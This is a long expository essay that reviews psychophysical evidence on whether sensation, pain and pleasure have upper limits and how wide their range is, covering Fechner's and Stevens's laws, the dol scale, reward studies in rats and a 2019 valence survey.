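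Stevens's preferred method was magnitude estimation. The experimenter presents a light, for instance, and calls its brightness 10. The participant then gives other lights numbers in proportion, so that one which looks twice as bright gets 20. In another version, participants choose their own starting number. Stevens found that the typical numbers follow a power law:

*S* = *aI*ᵖ

Here *a* depends on the units and the exponent *p* differs from one kind of stimulus to another. Stevens put the exponent at about 0.3 for brightness and loudness and about 3.5 for electric current through the fingers. A tenfold increase in the energy of a sound therefore makes it about twice as loud, while doubling the current makes a shock feel about eleven times as strong. Later experiments gave lower exponents for shock, including one of 2.26, which would make the doubled current feel about five times as strong.

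The exponent also depends on how we measure the stimulus. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* lists 0.67 for loudness, roughly double Stevens's figure, because it uses sound pressure rather than energy. Energy grows as the square of pressure, so the two exponents describe nearly the same relation between sound and loudness.

According to the Acoustical Society of America's *Stevens power law*, equal ratios of stimuli produce equal differences in sensation under Fechner's law, but equal ratios of sensation under Stevens's. We can also derive Stevens's power law from Weber's law by changing step 3 so that each JND multiplies the sensation by a constant, such as 1.03, instead of adding a constant to it. The same data on what people can tell apart therefore fit both formulas.

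### Why neither formula contains a ceiling

Under Fechner's law, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, which rises slowly but has no upper limit. Each doubling of the stimulus strengthens the sensation by the same amount, however strong it already is. A power law with a small exponent also sets no upper limit on sensation, though the stimulus must grow much faster than the sensation. If the exponent for brightness is one third, a light needs a thousand times the energy to look ten times as bright, and a million times the energy to look a hundred times as bright.

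The formulas are not evidence that real sensations can grow without limit, because they describe only the range in which people have made judgements. A curve that eventually levels off can look almost exactly like a power law well below its ceiling. If there is a limit, it must come from the sense organ or the brain, for instance because nerve cells cannot fire any faster. Stevens mentions one sensation that does peak, the saturation of a colour. As a light of a single wavelength gets more intense, its colour at first looks more saturated, but past a certain intensity it turns whitish and the saturation falls.

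Sometimes the stimulus reaches its maximum before the sensation does. Water can dissolve only so much sugar, so a sugar solution can be only so sweet, even if the tongue and brain could respond to a sweeter one.

### Teghtsoonian's constant range

The senses handle very different ranges of stimuli. The eye and the ear can distinguish intensities over a range of at least millions to one, while the usable range of electric current through the fingertips is only about three to one. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Teghtsoonian proposed that the range of sensation is nevertheless the same in every sense. The ratio between the sensations produced by the loudest tolerable sound and the faintest audible one would equal the ratio for the strongest tolerable shock and the weakest detectable one, and every loudness would have a matching brightness, smell or heaviness. He developed the idea in 1973 and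 returned to it in *Range of acceptable stimulus intensities* (Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian, 1997).

The proposal would explain why the exponents differ. Suppose the strongest sensation in every sense is *C* times the weakest, and the strongest usable stimulus is *R* times the weakest. The power law then gives *C* = *R*ᵖ, so *p* = log *C* / log *R*. Shock would have a large exponent because a small range of current produces the whole range of sensation.

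Teghtsoonian tested this on 21 studies by Stevens and his colleagues. He assumed that experimenters try to cover as much of each sense's range as possible, and so cover about the same proportion each time. The exponents correlated at .935 with 1/log *R*, where *R* was the range of stimuli the experimenter had chosen. The average value of log *C* was 1.53, which makes the strongest sensation in these studies about 34 times the weakest. If the experimenters covered 75% of each sense's full range on a logarithmic scale, the ratio over the full range would be about 100 to 1.

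The 75% is only an illustrative guess. If the experimenters had covered half the range instead, the full ratio would be more than 1,000 to 1.

The main criticism came from the psychologist E. C. Poulton, who thought the constant was an artefact of the method. Suppose people use roughly the same spread of numbers, say from 1 to 34, whatever they are judging. A narrow range of shocks and a wide range of lights will then both get numbers from 1 to 34. The exponent will be large for shock and small for light, as Teghtsoonian found, even if the sensations themselves cover very different ranges, and *C* would reflect how people use numbers. Similarly, *What are we estimating* reports that estimates of Stevens's exponents often shift with the range of stimuli and with how researchers average the results.

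According to Rubin (1976), Teghtsoonian showed in 1973 that changing the range of stimuli within one sense changes the exponent, but by much less than exponents differ between senses. Poulton accepted the result but kept his interpretation. In *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum*, Rubin then looked at people's judgements of how common English words are, which don't involve sensation. If the constant came from how people use numbers, it should appear here too. The exponent for these judgements is about 0.70, so if the constant held, the most common words in the experiment would be about 150 times as common as the rarest, but they were 300,000 times as common. This counts against the idea that people always spread the same range of numbers over whatever they judge. It is weaker evidence about the senses, since judging how common a word is may be very different from judging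 how loud a tone is.

In the 1997 study, twenty participants chose the range for each of five stimuli by setting the weakest and strongest levels they found acceptable and reasonably comfortable. In a later session they received numbers from 1 to 35 and produced a stimulus to match each one. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian compared the exponents from that session with those they predicted by dividing 1.53 by the logarithm of each range.

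| Stimulus | Strongest acceptable level as a multiple of the weakest | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 166 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heaviness | 13 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| Vigour of a sniff | 8 | 1.72 | 2.13 |
| Force of handgrip | 7 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| Electric shock | 3 | 3.06 | 2.62 |

The predictions are fairly good, but Poulton's worry applies here as well. The numbers from 1 to 35 span almost exactly 1.53 logarithmic units. If people had simply remembered their earlier limits and matched them to the smallest and largest numbers, the predictions would have fit anyway. To check, Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian looked at the first stimulus each person matched, before anyone knew what numbers to expect. They found no significant difference from later matches. But they had enough data to compare only loudness, handgrip and shock, and only four or five people had judged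 each of those first, so the check could easily have missed an effect. For shock, the typical exponent was 2.21 among people who judged it first and 2.76 among the rest.

If Teghtsoonian is right, all the senses probably share a limit in the brain, because it would be a strange coincidence if such different sense organs all reached their limits at the same felt strength. But people in the study were asked to stay within a comfortable range. Even a well-established ratio of 34 to 1 would therefore not cover severe pain, and we would still not know how much stronger agony is than the strongest shock a volunteer will accept.

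### Two readings of Weber's law

Fechner and Stevens disagreed about how large a just-noticeable difference (JND) feels. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, connects a similar disagreement to the range of experience. He describes two explanations for why a person who cannot tell 100 grams from 105 also cannot tell 200 from 210.

On the compression reading, the senses convert the stimulus to roughly its logarithm before it reaches experience. A huge range of stimuli becomes a modest range of feelings, and equal steps in the compressed signal produce equal steps in feeling. On the wide-range reading, the senses pass on the intensity of the stimulus fairly faithfully, and experience covers a huge range. We miss small differences between strong experiences because the smallest difference we can notice grows in proportion to their intensity. The experiences of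 lifting 200 and 210 grams would then differ in intensity by twice as much as those of lifting 100 and 105 grams, and we would still fail to notice the difference.

Gómez-Emilsson thinks the wide-range reading is much closer to the truth for valence. His main evidence is people's accounts of extreme experiences and a small survey. He also points out that bursts of brain activity vary enormously in size, with a few very large ones making up much of the total. He offers this only as an aid to intuition, and it can hardly be more, since a burst ten times as large need not feel ten times as strong.

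Even if each JND multiplies feeling instead of adding to it, the range of experience may not be huge, depending on how many JNDs there are and how much each one multiplies the feeling. Teghtsoonian estimated that a JND raises a sensation by about 3% in every sense. At that rate it takes about 156 JNDs to make a sensation 100 times as strong. If each JND raised the sensation by 10% instead, the same 156 JNDs would make it nearly three million times as strong. To support the claim that pleasure and pain have a huge range, we would need to know the corresponding percentage for valence, which can't be derived from Weber's law.

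Experiments that test which stimuli people can tell apart cannot decide between the two readings, because both were designed to explain the same results. We need another way to compare the sizes of felt differences, such as asking people to find the midpoint between two stimuli. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Joseph Plateau asked eight artists to paint a grey halfway between black and white. For weights of 100 and 400 grams, the midpoint on the compression reading is 200 grams, because 100 to 200 and 200 to 400 are both doublings. If felt heaviness is instead proportional to weight, the midpoint is 250 grams.

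Stevens reports that for quantities such as loudness and heaviness, people set midpoints lower than their own magnitude estimates would predict, which shifts the results towards the compression reading. He called this a bias, arguing that people overrate the size of differences near the bottom of a range because they find them easier to detect. He also noted that the order in which people meet the stimuli strongly affects where they put the midpoint. But someone who favours the compression reading can reply that the midpoints are right and the magnitude estimates are biased.

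Recordings from nerves and the brain could help test the compression reading. It would become much more plausible if activity in the sensory nerves rose with the logarithm of the stimulus and stayed logarithmic through every later stage of processing. The later stages matter because the brain might expand a signal that the nerves had compressed. We would also have to assume that feeling is proportional to the recorded brain activity, which nobody has shown. Valence is harder still, because even if the sensation of heat is compressed, it might be unpleasant out of proportion to how hot it feels.

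### Whether the scales measure feeling

Some critics think that none of this measures feeling. A JND is defined by how often people answer correctly. A kitchen scale also has a smallest detectable difference, and we could count the JNDs between an empty pan and a full one, but the scale feels nothing. Fechner's method measures feeling only if we assume that there are feelings behind the answers and that each JND changes them by the same amount.

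In magnitude estimation, people report what they feel, but the results also depend on how they turn feelings into numbers. Suppose that loudness grows as Fechner's law describes, by an equal amount with each doubling of the sound's intensity, and that people multiply their number by 1.2 for each of these equal steps. Their numbers will follow a power law exactly, even though the loudness they feel grows logarithmically. From the sounds and numbers alone, the experimenter cannot tell how much of the curve comes from hearing and how much from the way people use numbers.

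Participants may also judge the stimulus instead of the sensation. Psychologists call this the "stimulus error", as when someone estimates how many decibels the earphones are producing instead of how loud the tone seems. Stevens observed that some experienced judges can do either task at will, which suggests that they can tell the two apart. The psychologist Gregory Lockhead denied that people judge amounts of a single attribute at all. He pointed out that people stop seeing an image that stays perfectly still on the retina, so brightness cannot depend only on how much light arrives.

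Fechner's defence, published in English as *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*, was that all measurement rests on judgements of equality. To measure a plank in feet, we judge that several lengths are equal and count how many of them it contains. Measuring length does rely on judgement, but we can lay rulers end to end and check that their lengths add up, whereas we cannot make a loud sound by playing faint ones one after another.

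A better reply appeals to experiments that don't use numbers. In one that Stevens describes, observers looked at two lights of different brightness and adjusted two sounds until the ratio between their loudnesses seemed to match the ratio between the brightnesses. They set the sounds to about the same physical ratio as the lights, which is what we would expect if brightness and loudness have similar exponents. An odd habit with numbers cannot explain this result, because the observers used none. Nor can the ability to tell one light from another, because they were comparing lights with sounds. The simplest explanation is that lights and sounds both vary in felt strength and that people can compare these strengths. This is much the same reasoning by which we infer that a thermometer measures temperature before we know what temperature is. (Comparing felt strengths between two people is a harder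 problem, since nobody can feel both.)

The reply is good, but it doesn't show which scale is correct. If brightness and loudness both grow logarithmically, lights and sounds that feel equally strong will still be related by a power law. Setting *K*₁ log(*I*₁/*a*₁) equal to *K*₂ log(*I*₂/*a*₂), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weakest detectable light and sound, makes *I*₁ proportional to *I*₂ raised to the power *K*₂/*K*₁. Observers who match ratios may likewise be matching felt differences without realising it. So these experiments give good reason to think that people can rank and match the strengths of their sensations, but they cannot show that the strongest sensation is 34 times, or a million times, as intense as the weakest.

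## Whether pain and pleasure level off as their causes grow

An experimenter can strengthen a painful stimulus and see whether people stop reporting any increase in pain, even without knowing how large each step in feeling is. In the 1940s three researchers in New York did this to themselves and concluded that pain has a ceiling. Later researchers sent electric pulses into the brains of rats and found that the reward value of the pulses also stops growing. But a response can level off because nerve endings or nerve fibres have reached their limit, even if the feeling could still grow.

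### The dol scale

In *Studies on Pain*, Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947) focused a 500-watt lamp on a patch of skin for three seconds at a time. They blackened the skin with India ink so it would absorb all the heat. The heat began to hurt at about 220 millicalories per second per square centimetre, the unit used for all the heat figures below.

The researchers took turns as subject and observer. The subject felt a standard stimulus and then three test stimuli, and judged from memory whether each test hurt more than the standard, less, or the same. A difference counted as a just noticeable difference (JND) if the subject recognised it in two trials out of three. Near the pain threshold, the JND was about 7 units, or 3% of the stimulus. The percentage stayed near 3 up to about 320 units, and then the JND grew quickly, to 60 units at 480 and 200 units at 680. Subjects could not tell 480 from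 580, and could barely tell 480 from 680. Heat above 680 seemed to cause no noticeable increase in pain, so the researchers called the pain at 680 the "ceiling pain".

They counted 21 JNDs between the threshold and the ceiling. If the JND had stayed at 3% all the way to 680, there would have been about 38. They cited about 570 for brightness, from darkness to dazzling light. People can usually tell two pains apart only if the pains differ by at least two JNDs, so the researchers defined a unit of two JNDs, the dol. The ceiling pain was therefore 10.5 dols.

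| Heat | Pain in dols | Damage to the forearm |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0 | None described |
| 290 | 5 | None described |
| 365 | 8 | None described |
| 480 | 10 | Reddening |
| 680 | 10.5 | Blisters |
| About 1,000 | 10.5 | Death of tissue |

The scale rests on Fechner's assumption that every JND adds the same amount of feeling. To test this, Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1948), in *Studies on Pain*, gave 70 medical students an eight-dol pain and asked them to judge other pains, ranging from one to eight dols in random order, as fractions of it. For each level of heat, the students' average answer was generally within one dol of the scale. The researchers also took the test, and their averages matched the scale exactly. They concluded that a four-dol pain is twice as intense as a two-dol pain.

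The test supports the dol scale less than it appears to. The five-dol stimulus is 70 units above the threshold and the eight-dol stimulus is 145 above it. If pain grew in proportion to the heat above the threshold, the students should have judged the weaker pain to be about 3.9 dols. The dol scale's prediction is only about a dol higher, and the students' averages were not much more precise than that. The researchers' own answers fit the scale better, but they had built it and had long practice with it. Four students at first gave inconsistent answers, sometimes calling a one-dol pain six dols, and the researchers retested them until most gave normal ones. More importantly, the eight-dol stimulus was only 365 units, and the students never felt stimuli between 480 and 680 units, where pain was supposed to level off.

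Some older ratings did include stronger heat. Before the dol scale existed, three subjects rated the pain from the lamp on a scale of one to ten, where ten meant the worst pain they had ever felt. They rated some of the strongest stimuli 11 and 12. Hardy and colleagues explained that the subjects had no standard pain to compare with and stretched the scale when they found they could feel more pain than they had imagined. If so, a person's idea of the worst possible pain can be too low. The older ratings agreed well with the dol scale except at the highest intensities. We would expect this pattern if pain kept growing after people became bad at noticing the increases, although 45 ratings by three people are not much evidence.

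### Whether the ceiling was a limit on pain

The evidence that pain stopped growing at 680 is also thin. Of the five people who compared 480 with 680, three thought 680 hurt more and two felt no difference. Two people found 1,100 definitely more painful than 480. Only one person is reported to have compared 680 with 1,100, and that person could not tell them apart.

Hardy and colleagues had another reason to believe in the ceiling. The pain from weaker stimuli built up over the three seconds, while the pain from the strongest stimuli reached its full strength early and then stayed level. Pain at its maximum would behave this way, but so would pain if the heat quickly destroyed the nerve endings that detect it. The researchers noticed that the strongest stimuli produced a deep ache as well as a burning feeling, and suggested that damage had disabled most of the nerve endings near the surface.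 Dead nerve endings cannot respond to more heat, so the pain could have levelled off even if the brain was still able to produce more.

The researchers' own figures also show that pains can differ in intensity even when people cannot tell them apart. Subjects could not tell 480 from 580, and with a JND of 200 at 680, they could not tell 580 from 680 either. But three of the five people who compared 480 with 680 felt that 680 was worse. At least one of the two smaller increases, from 480 to 580 or from 580 to 680, must therefore have made the pain stronger, at least on average, without people reliably noticing. The increase from 680 to 1,100 might have done the same.

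The heat also covered very little skin. In earlier threshold experiments with the same type of lamp, the patch was 3.5 square centimetres, according to *Discrediting the “Discrediting” of Psychophysics* (Nizami and Barnes, 2022). A scald over a whole arm excites far more nerve endings. Different pains can also add together. In *Integration of Noxious Stimulation Across Separate Somatosensory Communications Systems*, people received painful electric shocks and painfully loud noises at the same time, and most rated the combination at roughly the sum of the two. If that held for stronger pains, someone with a burn on one arm that already hurt as much as it could would still be able to feel more pain overall from a second burn on the other arm.

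It may not hold for stronger pains, because one pain can dull another. Hardy and Javert, in *Studies on Pain*, avoided measuring women's pain thresholds during contractions because a pain in one part of the body makes other parts less sensitive. A second burn might therefore add less than the first, and a third might add almost nothing. Comparing one burn at the pain ceiling with two would help settle this, but inflicting them would be hard to justify.

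Hardy and Javert measured the labour pains of 13 women by heating the back of each woman's hand until the heat seemed to hurt as much as her last contraction. The pains were mostly below two dols early in labour and rose to between seven and ten dols towards the end of its first stage. In the second stage, one woman's pain matched 10.5 dols. The researchers had repeatedly warned her about blistering, but she insisted on continuing, and the strongest tests gave her second-degree burns. Hardy and Javert described 10.5 dols as the most intense pain anyone can experience.

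Their method could not have given a figure above 10.5 dols. Even if a contraction had hurt twice as much as the strongest heat pain, that heat pain would still have been the closest match. The woman could presumably have said that no amount of heat hurt as much as the contraction. If she instead found the two equal, that is some evidence that pains with very different causes have the same limit, though it rests on the judgement of one woman who was in labour and had burnt hands.

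### Later experiments and Beecher's criticism

By 1950 more than twenty research teams had published results from the lamp, which became known as the dolorimeter. Most wanted to know how far a painkiller raised the threshold at which heat began to hurt. They had trouble reproducing the steady thresholds that Hardy, Wolff and Goodell had reported. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher objected that a brief burn in a laboratory is too unlike the pain of illness, which may warn a patient of disaster. He preferred to give painkillers to patients recovering from surgery and ask how much relief they felt. By the early 1950s the main funders had moved to his clinical trials (Tousignant 2011, *The Rise and Fall of the Dolorimeter*).

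As Nizami and Barnes argue, Beecher seems to have attacked the use of thresholds to test painkillers, not the counting of JNDs, though he is sometimes said to have discredited the dol scale. His 1957 review, *Prototype for the Quantitative Study of Subjective Responses*, concludes that nobody has shown the pain threshold to be constant and that it has no dependable relation to what painkillers do, but neither point concerns a ceiling on pain.

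Beecher also thought that every pain combines a sensation with the mind's reaction to it, that no experiment had satisfactorily separated the two, and that painkillers work mainly on the reaction. If he was right, a limit on the sensation would not show how bad a pain can become for someone who is frightened or exhausted. Hardy and his colleagues could accept this, since they told subjects to judge a pain's intensity and set aside their overall distress. Their ceiling would then apply only to the sensation.

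In *Thermally induced pain, the Dol scale, and the psychophysical power law*, Adair, Stevens and Marks (1968) later used radiant heat again to test how pain grows with heat. According to Lautenbacher, Moltner and Strian (1992), in *Psychophysical features of the transition from pure heat perception to heat pain*, they found a power law with an exponent near 1, which means that pain grows roughly in proportion to how far the heat exceeds some threshold. With an exponent of 1 and a threshold of 220, a stimulus of 480 hurts 3.7 times as much as one of 290, compared with twice as much on the dol scale.

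Experiments with a hot plate pressed against the skin have found steeper growth. In *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures* (1983), volunteers and patients with chronic pain rated five-second stimuli between 43 and 51 °C by marking a point on a line. The exponent was 2.1 for pain intensity and 3.8 for unpleasantness. If we measure temperature from 35 °C, as later critics say such studies did, 51 °C is twice as far above that baseline as 43 °C. The power laws imply that the pain at 51 °C was about four times as intense and about fourteen times as unpleasant as at 43 °C.

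Lautenbacher and colleagues think these exponents are too high because the curves start at temperatures that are merely warm. They tested 25 people with stimuli just above and just below each person's pain threshold. Two straight lines, with the steeper one above the threshold, fitted the ratings as well as a power law did. The two sides disagree about whether heat pain grows in a straight line or speeds up, but neither found it slowing down in the range they tested. Their results don't show what happens at temperatures that would badly burn a volunteer.

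### Brain-stimulation reward in rats

An electrode in the brain avoids one of the problems with the lamp, because the stimulus does not pass through a sense organ. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, describe how James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where its brain had been electrically stimulated. He and Peter Milner then found that the rat would work hard for more. Rats press a lever especially vigorously for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a large group of nerve fibres through the base of the brain. The stimulation comes in short trains of pulses. A stronger current excites more fibres, and a higher pulse frequency makes each fibre fire more often.

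How fast a rat presses a lever for brain stimulation is a poor measure of how rewarding the stimulation is, because a rat already pressing as fast as it can cannot speed up for a better reward. *Spatiotemporal integration in medial forebrain bundle stimulation* (1991) examined priming, in which stimulation makes a rat keener to get more of it. Good priming needed substantially more stimulation than making rats work at their maximum rate did. So at least one effect of the stimulation can keep growing after performance has levelled off.

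Researchers can avoid this problem by giving rats a choice. In *Effect of current on the maximum possible reward* (1991), rats could press either of two levers, each delivering rewards after unpredictable delays. The researchers judged how rewarding a half-second train of pulses was by how strongly a rat preferred the lever that delivered it. As the pulse frequency rose, the preference grew until it levelled off somewhere between 200 and 631 pulses per second. A stronger current made the reward level off at a lower frequency but raised its maximum.

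This result is hard to explain by a single limit, because a stronger current both raised the rats' maximum reward and made the reward level off at a lower frequency. If the only limit were how fast a fibre can fire, a stronger current would raise the maximum by exciting more fibres, but the reward would level off at the same frequency as before. If the only limit were in a later part of the brain that adds up the signals, a stronger current would reach that limit at a lower frequency but would not raise the maximum.

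Peter Shizgal's laboratory has developed a model with both limits. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* describes it, drawing on work by Simmons and Gallistel (1994) and others. In the model, the fibres' firing rate keeps up with the pulses at first but levels off at very high frequencies, above about 300 pulses per second. The brain then adds up the fibres' impulses and converts the total into a reward value along an S-shaped curve, which also levels off. With a weak current, the fibres could reach their maximum firing rate before the reward curve flattened, while with a strong current the curve could flatten first, at a higher value and a lower frequency. That would explain the 1991 results. The model also predicts that the maximum reward value eventually stops rising, even if the current keeps getting stronger.

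To test the model, researchers vary the pulse frequency and how long a rat must hold down a lever to earn each reward. Solomon (2014) describes the method in a thesis from the same university. Roughly, a rat should be willing to work longer for a higher pulse frequency if it makes the stimulation more rewarding, but not if the reward has levelled off. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, retested the prediction that changing the length of a pulse train changes the pulse frequency needed to produce half of the maximum reward. Earlier experiments had supported this prediction.

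The model also helps to show where in the reward pathway the levelling off occurs. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* reports that the stimulated fibres kept up perfectly with every frequency tested, up to 316 pulses per second. If other rats are similar, a reward that stops growing at 200 pulses per second must be limited at a later stage than those fibres. The fibres themselves may be the limit when a reward levels off at 600.

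In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, researchers used light instead of electricity to stimulate cells that release dopamine. As the light grew stronger, the maximum rate at which rats worked for the stimulation levelled off in four of the seven rats but kept rising in the other three. The levelling off does not show that the reward had peaked, because rats can only work so fast. In the three rats whose rate kept rising, any limit lies beyond the range tested.

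### Whether reward value is felt pleasure

These experiments measure what rats choose and how hard they work. Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, uses "utility" to mean the basis for choice, so if an animal consistently chooses one option over another, the first has the higher utility. This definition does not mention feelings, so a machine that always picked the larger of two numbers would also have utilities in this sense.

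A rat may work hard for stimulation of its medial forebrain bundle without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that this stimulation produces eager anticipation, and that enjoyment depends on a different part of the brain. Pallikaras and Shizgal cite studies of people with depression that support this distinction. Depressed patients are less willing than others to work for rewards, but they do not reliably rate the taste of sugar solutions as less pleasant. If choice and enjoyment can vary separately, a rat's pleasure might keep growing after its choices have stopped changing, or it might level off much earlier. It is also possible that the stimulation was never pleasant.

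Unlike rats, people could say what they feel. Doctors have stimulated what they take to be the corresponding bundle in patients with severe depression that other treatments did not relieve, and Pallikaras and Shizgal suggest finding out whether this changes the patients' motivation, choices or enjoyment. If enjoyment stopped growing at the same strength of stimulation as willingness to work, we could learn more about pleasure from the rat experiments. But doctors use the stimulation to relieve depression, so they have no reason to turn up the current far enough to find the strongest pleasure a person can feel.

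### Limits in nerve cells

After each impulse, a nerve cell cannot fire again for roughly a thousandth of a second, a pause called the refractory period. A cell therefore cannot fire much more than a thousand times per second, and most fire far more slowly. If a brain has *N* cells and none can fire more than *r* times per second, it cannot produce more than *Nr* impulses per second. This limit holds even if firing rates vary continuously, so it does not depend on the brain having a finite number of states.

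We can't work out how strong the strongest feeling would be from a limit on firing alone. In a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of brain cells fire together, but the person loses consciousness. Brain cells also inhibit one another, so when some fire faster, others slow down or stop. An intense pain probably needs particular cells to fire strongly while others fire little or not at all. If so, the strongest feeling would occur when total brain activity is well below its maximum.

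Losing consciousness can limit pain even if the pain never levels off. Someone who always faints when a pain reaches a certain strength cannot feel a stronger one. The limit then depends on whatever makes them faint. If the cause is a fall in blood pressure, for example, a drug that kept their blood pressure up might raise the limit.

When a response levels off, some step between the cause and the response has generally reached its limit, but the curve does not show which one. One way to find out is to reach the later steps by another route. If heat on one arm has stopped adding pain but heat on the other arm still adds some, the limit was in the first arm or its nerves. If no route adds more pain, the limit is probably in a part of the brain that all the routes share. Even then, that part might produce the person's reports of pain rather than the pain itself.

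Even if we found that such a limit exists, we would still not know how high it is. Suppose that pain depends on the firing of one group of cells, which can fire at most a thousand times as fast as they do during the faintest pain. The intensity of the strongest pain would then depend on how felt intensity grows with the firing rate. If the two are proportional, the strongest pain is a thousand times as intense as the faintest. If intensity grows with the square of the firing rate, the strongest pain is a million times as intense. If each doubling of the firing rate adds an amount of pain equal to the faintest pain, the strongest is only about eleven times as intense.

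## How wide the human range of pleasure and pain is

Nobody knows how felt intensity grows with the firing of nerve cells, so we cannot yet use brain recordings to measure how much stronger our strongest feelings are than our faintest. Researchers can instead ask people to compare experiences they remember. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a small survey of this kind in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They argue that the strongest pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. They think researchers who use 0–10 ratings usually assume a ratio of about ten.

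### A range of a hundred or a range of ten

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Wealth has a heavy tail and adult height does not, since some people are thousands of times as rich as the average but nobody is even twice as tall. The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis is that the strongest pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for public policy. The rival hypothesis, "constrained valence", is that the strongest are at most ten times as intense as the mildest, or that anything stronger is too rare to matter. Neither hypothesis would hold if the strongest experiences were fifty times as intense as the mildest and common enough to matter.

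Pain can vary in intensity by more than a factor of ten even if people rate it from 0 to 10 in proportion to what they feel. A pain one hundredth as strong as the worst possible pain would be a 0.1, which they would round to 0. But people rate ordinary pains much higher than that, which makes a wide range harder to defend. On a proportional scale, if a headache is a 4 and the worst possible pain is a 10, the worst pain is only two and a half times as intense as the headache.

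Both hypotheses also depend on what counts as the mildest experience. If Kant was right that a sensation can always get weaker, there is no mildest pain, and we can make the ratio as large as we like by choosing a fainter pain to compare with. So the mildest pain has to be defined as something like the faintest one a person can notice. Even then, a wide range doesn't necessarily mean terrible pains. If two people's worst pains are equally bad, but one of them can notice a pain half as strong as the faintest one the other can notice, that person's range is twice as wide.

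### The survey

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ran their survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They received 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or people not answering seriously, leaving 97. The respondents named their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. They then said how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

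The researchers asked people to compare their two strongest experiences because they expected people to remember specific intense events better than mild ones. Comparing the strongest experience with the mildest would have measured the range more directly.

The median answer was a ratio of 2 for both pain and pleasure. After the researchers removed ambiguous and inconsistent answers, 77 people remained for each question, and at least three quarters of them answered 1.5 or more.

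To get from these answers to a range of 100, suppose that each step down from someone's strongest pain divides the intensity by the same number, *r*. Reaching a pain a hundredth as strong then takes log 100 / log *r* steps.

| Ratio between one step and the next | Steps needed to cover a range of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 | 11.4 |
| 1.2 | 25.3 |
| 1.1 | 48.3 |

At the median ratio, slightly more than six halvings are needed. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy find it easy to believe that about six halvings fit between the worst pain a person remembers and the mildest.

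That may be true, but the survey does not show it, because nobody was asked to compare pains further down their list. Someone whose worst pain was a kidney stone of intensity 10, and whose other pains ranged from 1 to 5, would give the median answer that the worst was twice as bad as the second worst. Yet their worst pain would be only ten times as intense as their mildest. To rule out such cases, researchers would have to ask for ratios further down the list, such as between the second and third pains or the fifth and tenth.

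If we can take the answers literally, they count against the view that the range is narrow and people have experienced most of it. If someone remembers ten pains spread evenly between 1 and 10, the top two will typically differ by less than 10%, so a typical ratio of 2 is surprising on that view.

### Memory, exaggeration and round numbers

There are several reasons not to take the answers literally. "Twice as bad" is often a way of saying "a lot worse". Respondents were also asked how many times worse the top experience was, which encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest whole number that means "worse" is 2. Someone who would have said "30% worse" if asked for a percentage might well have answered 2.

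Memory could distort the answers in either direction. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that people may exaggerate or play down past feelings to suit the story they now tell about their lives, and that bad memories tend to fade faster than good ones. Someone may also remember the worst pain of their life clearly but pick the second worst almost at random from a dozen others. The pain they pick would usually be milder than the true second worst, which would make the ratio too large.

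Other features of the survey may have made the ratios too small. People rated their experiences on the slider before giving the ratio, so someone who had entered a 10 and an 8 might have divided one by the other and answered 1.25. Most people have also never felt the worst pain a human can feel, so their memories do not cover the whole range.

The ratio people described was larger than the ratio of their two slider scores in 88% of cases for pleasure and 86% for pain. It was at least one and a half times as large in 59% of the pleasure answers and 65% of the pain answers. So the scores were not proportional to felt intensity, the described ratios were exaggerated, or both.

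The labels on the slider may explain part of the gap. The label at 8 described a pain so intense that it is hard to think of anything else. To follow the label, a person who had felt two such pains, one twice as bad as the other, had to rate both between 8 and 10, where the largest possible ratio between two ratings is 1.25.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the survey a pilot and recommend a larger one. They suggest checking whether each respondent tends to exaggerate, varying the order of the questions, and using diaries so that people rate experiences soon after having them. No one appears to have replicated the survey, so the most direct evidence for a hundredfold range is still the answers of fewer than 100 people in 2019.

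### What the simulations can show

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also compared the answers with two simulated populations. In one, the intensities of each person's experiences followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that arises when many small causes add together. In the other, they followed a lognormal distribution, which arises when the causes multiply and has a long tail of extreme values. In different versions of the simulation, each person remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The researchers divided each person's strongest experience by the second strongest and compared the results with the 77 answers about pleasure. The lognormal population matched the answers better in every version, and especially closely when people remembered 1,000 experiences.

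But the researchers first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1. This keeps the shape of the distribution but discards the size of the ratios, and the width of the range depends on their size. The simulations used a standard deviation of one. If this refers to the logarithm of intensity, as is usual for a lognormal distribution, a typical simulated person's most intense experience, out of 1,000 memories, is only about 1.2 times as intense as the second most intense. With ten memories, the ratio is about 1.5. Real people typically reported a ratio of 2. The simulated and real curves therefore had similar shapes, but the real ratios were much larger. The researchers note that a larger standard deviation would produce larger ratios.

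A few wild exaggerations could also make the answers look heavy-tailed, which would favour the lognormal. If one respondent says that their best experience was fifty times as good as their second best, rescaling pushes everyone else's answers towards zero.

The choice of distribution matters too, because the normal and the lognormal are only two of many. A power law can have an even heavier tail than the lognormal. Under a power law in which the chance of a pain being more than *x* times as intense as the mildest is 1/*x*, half of all people would have a worst pain at least twice as intense as their second worst, however many pains they remembered. That matches the median answer exactly, but a population of people like the one with the kidney stone, whose range is ten, would match it too.

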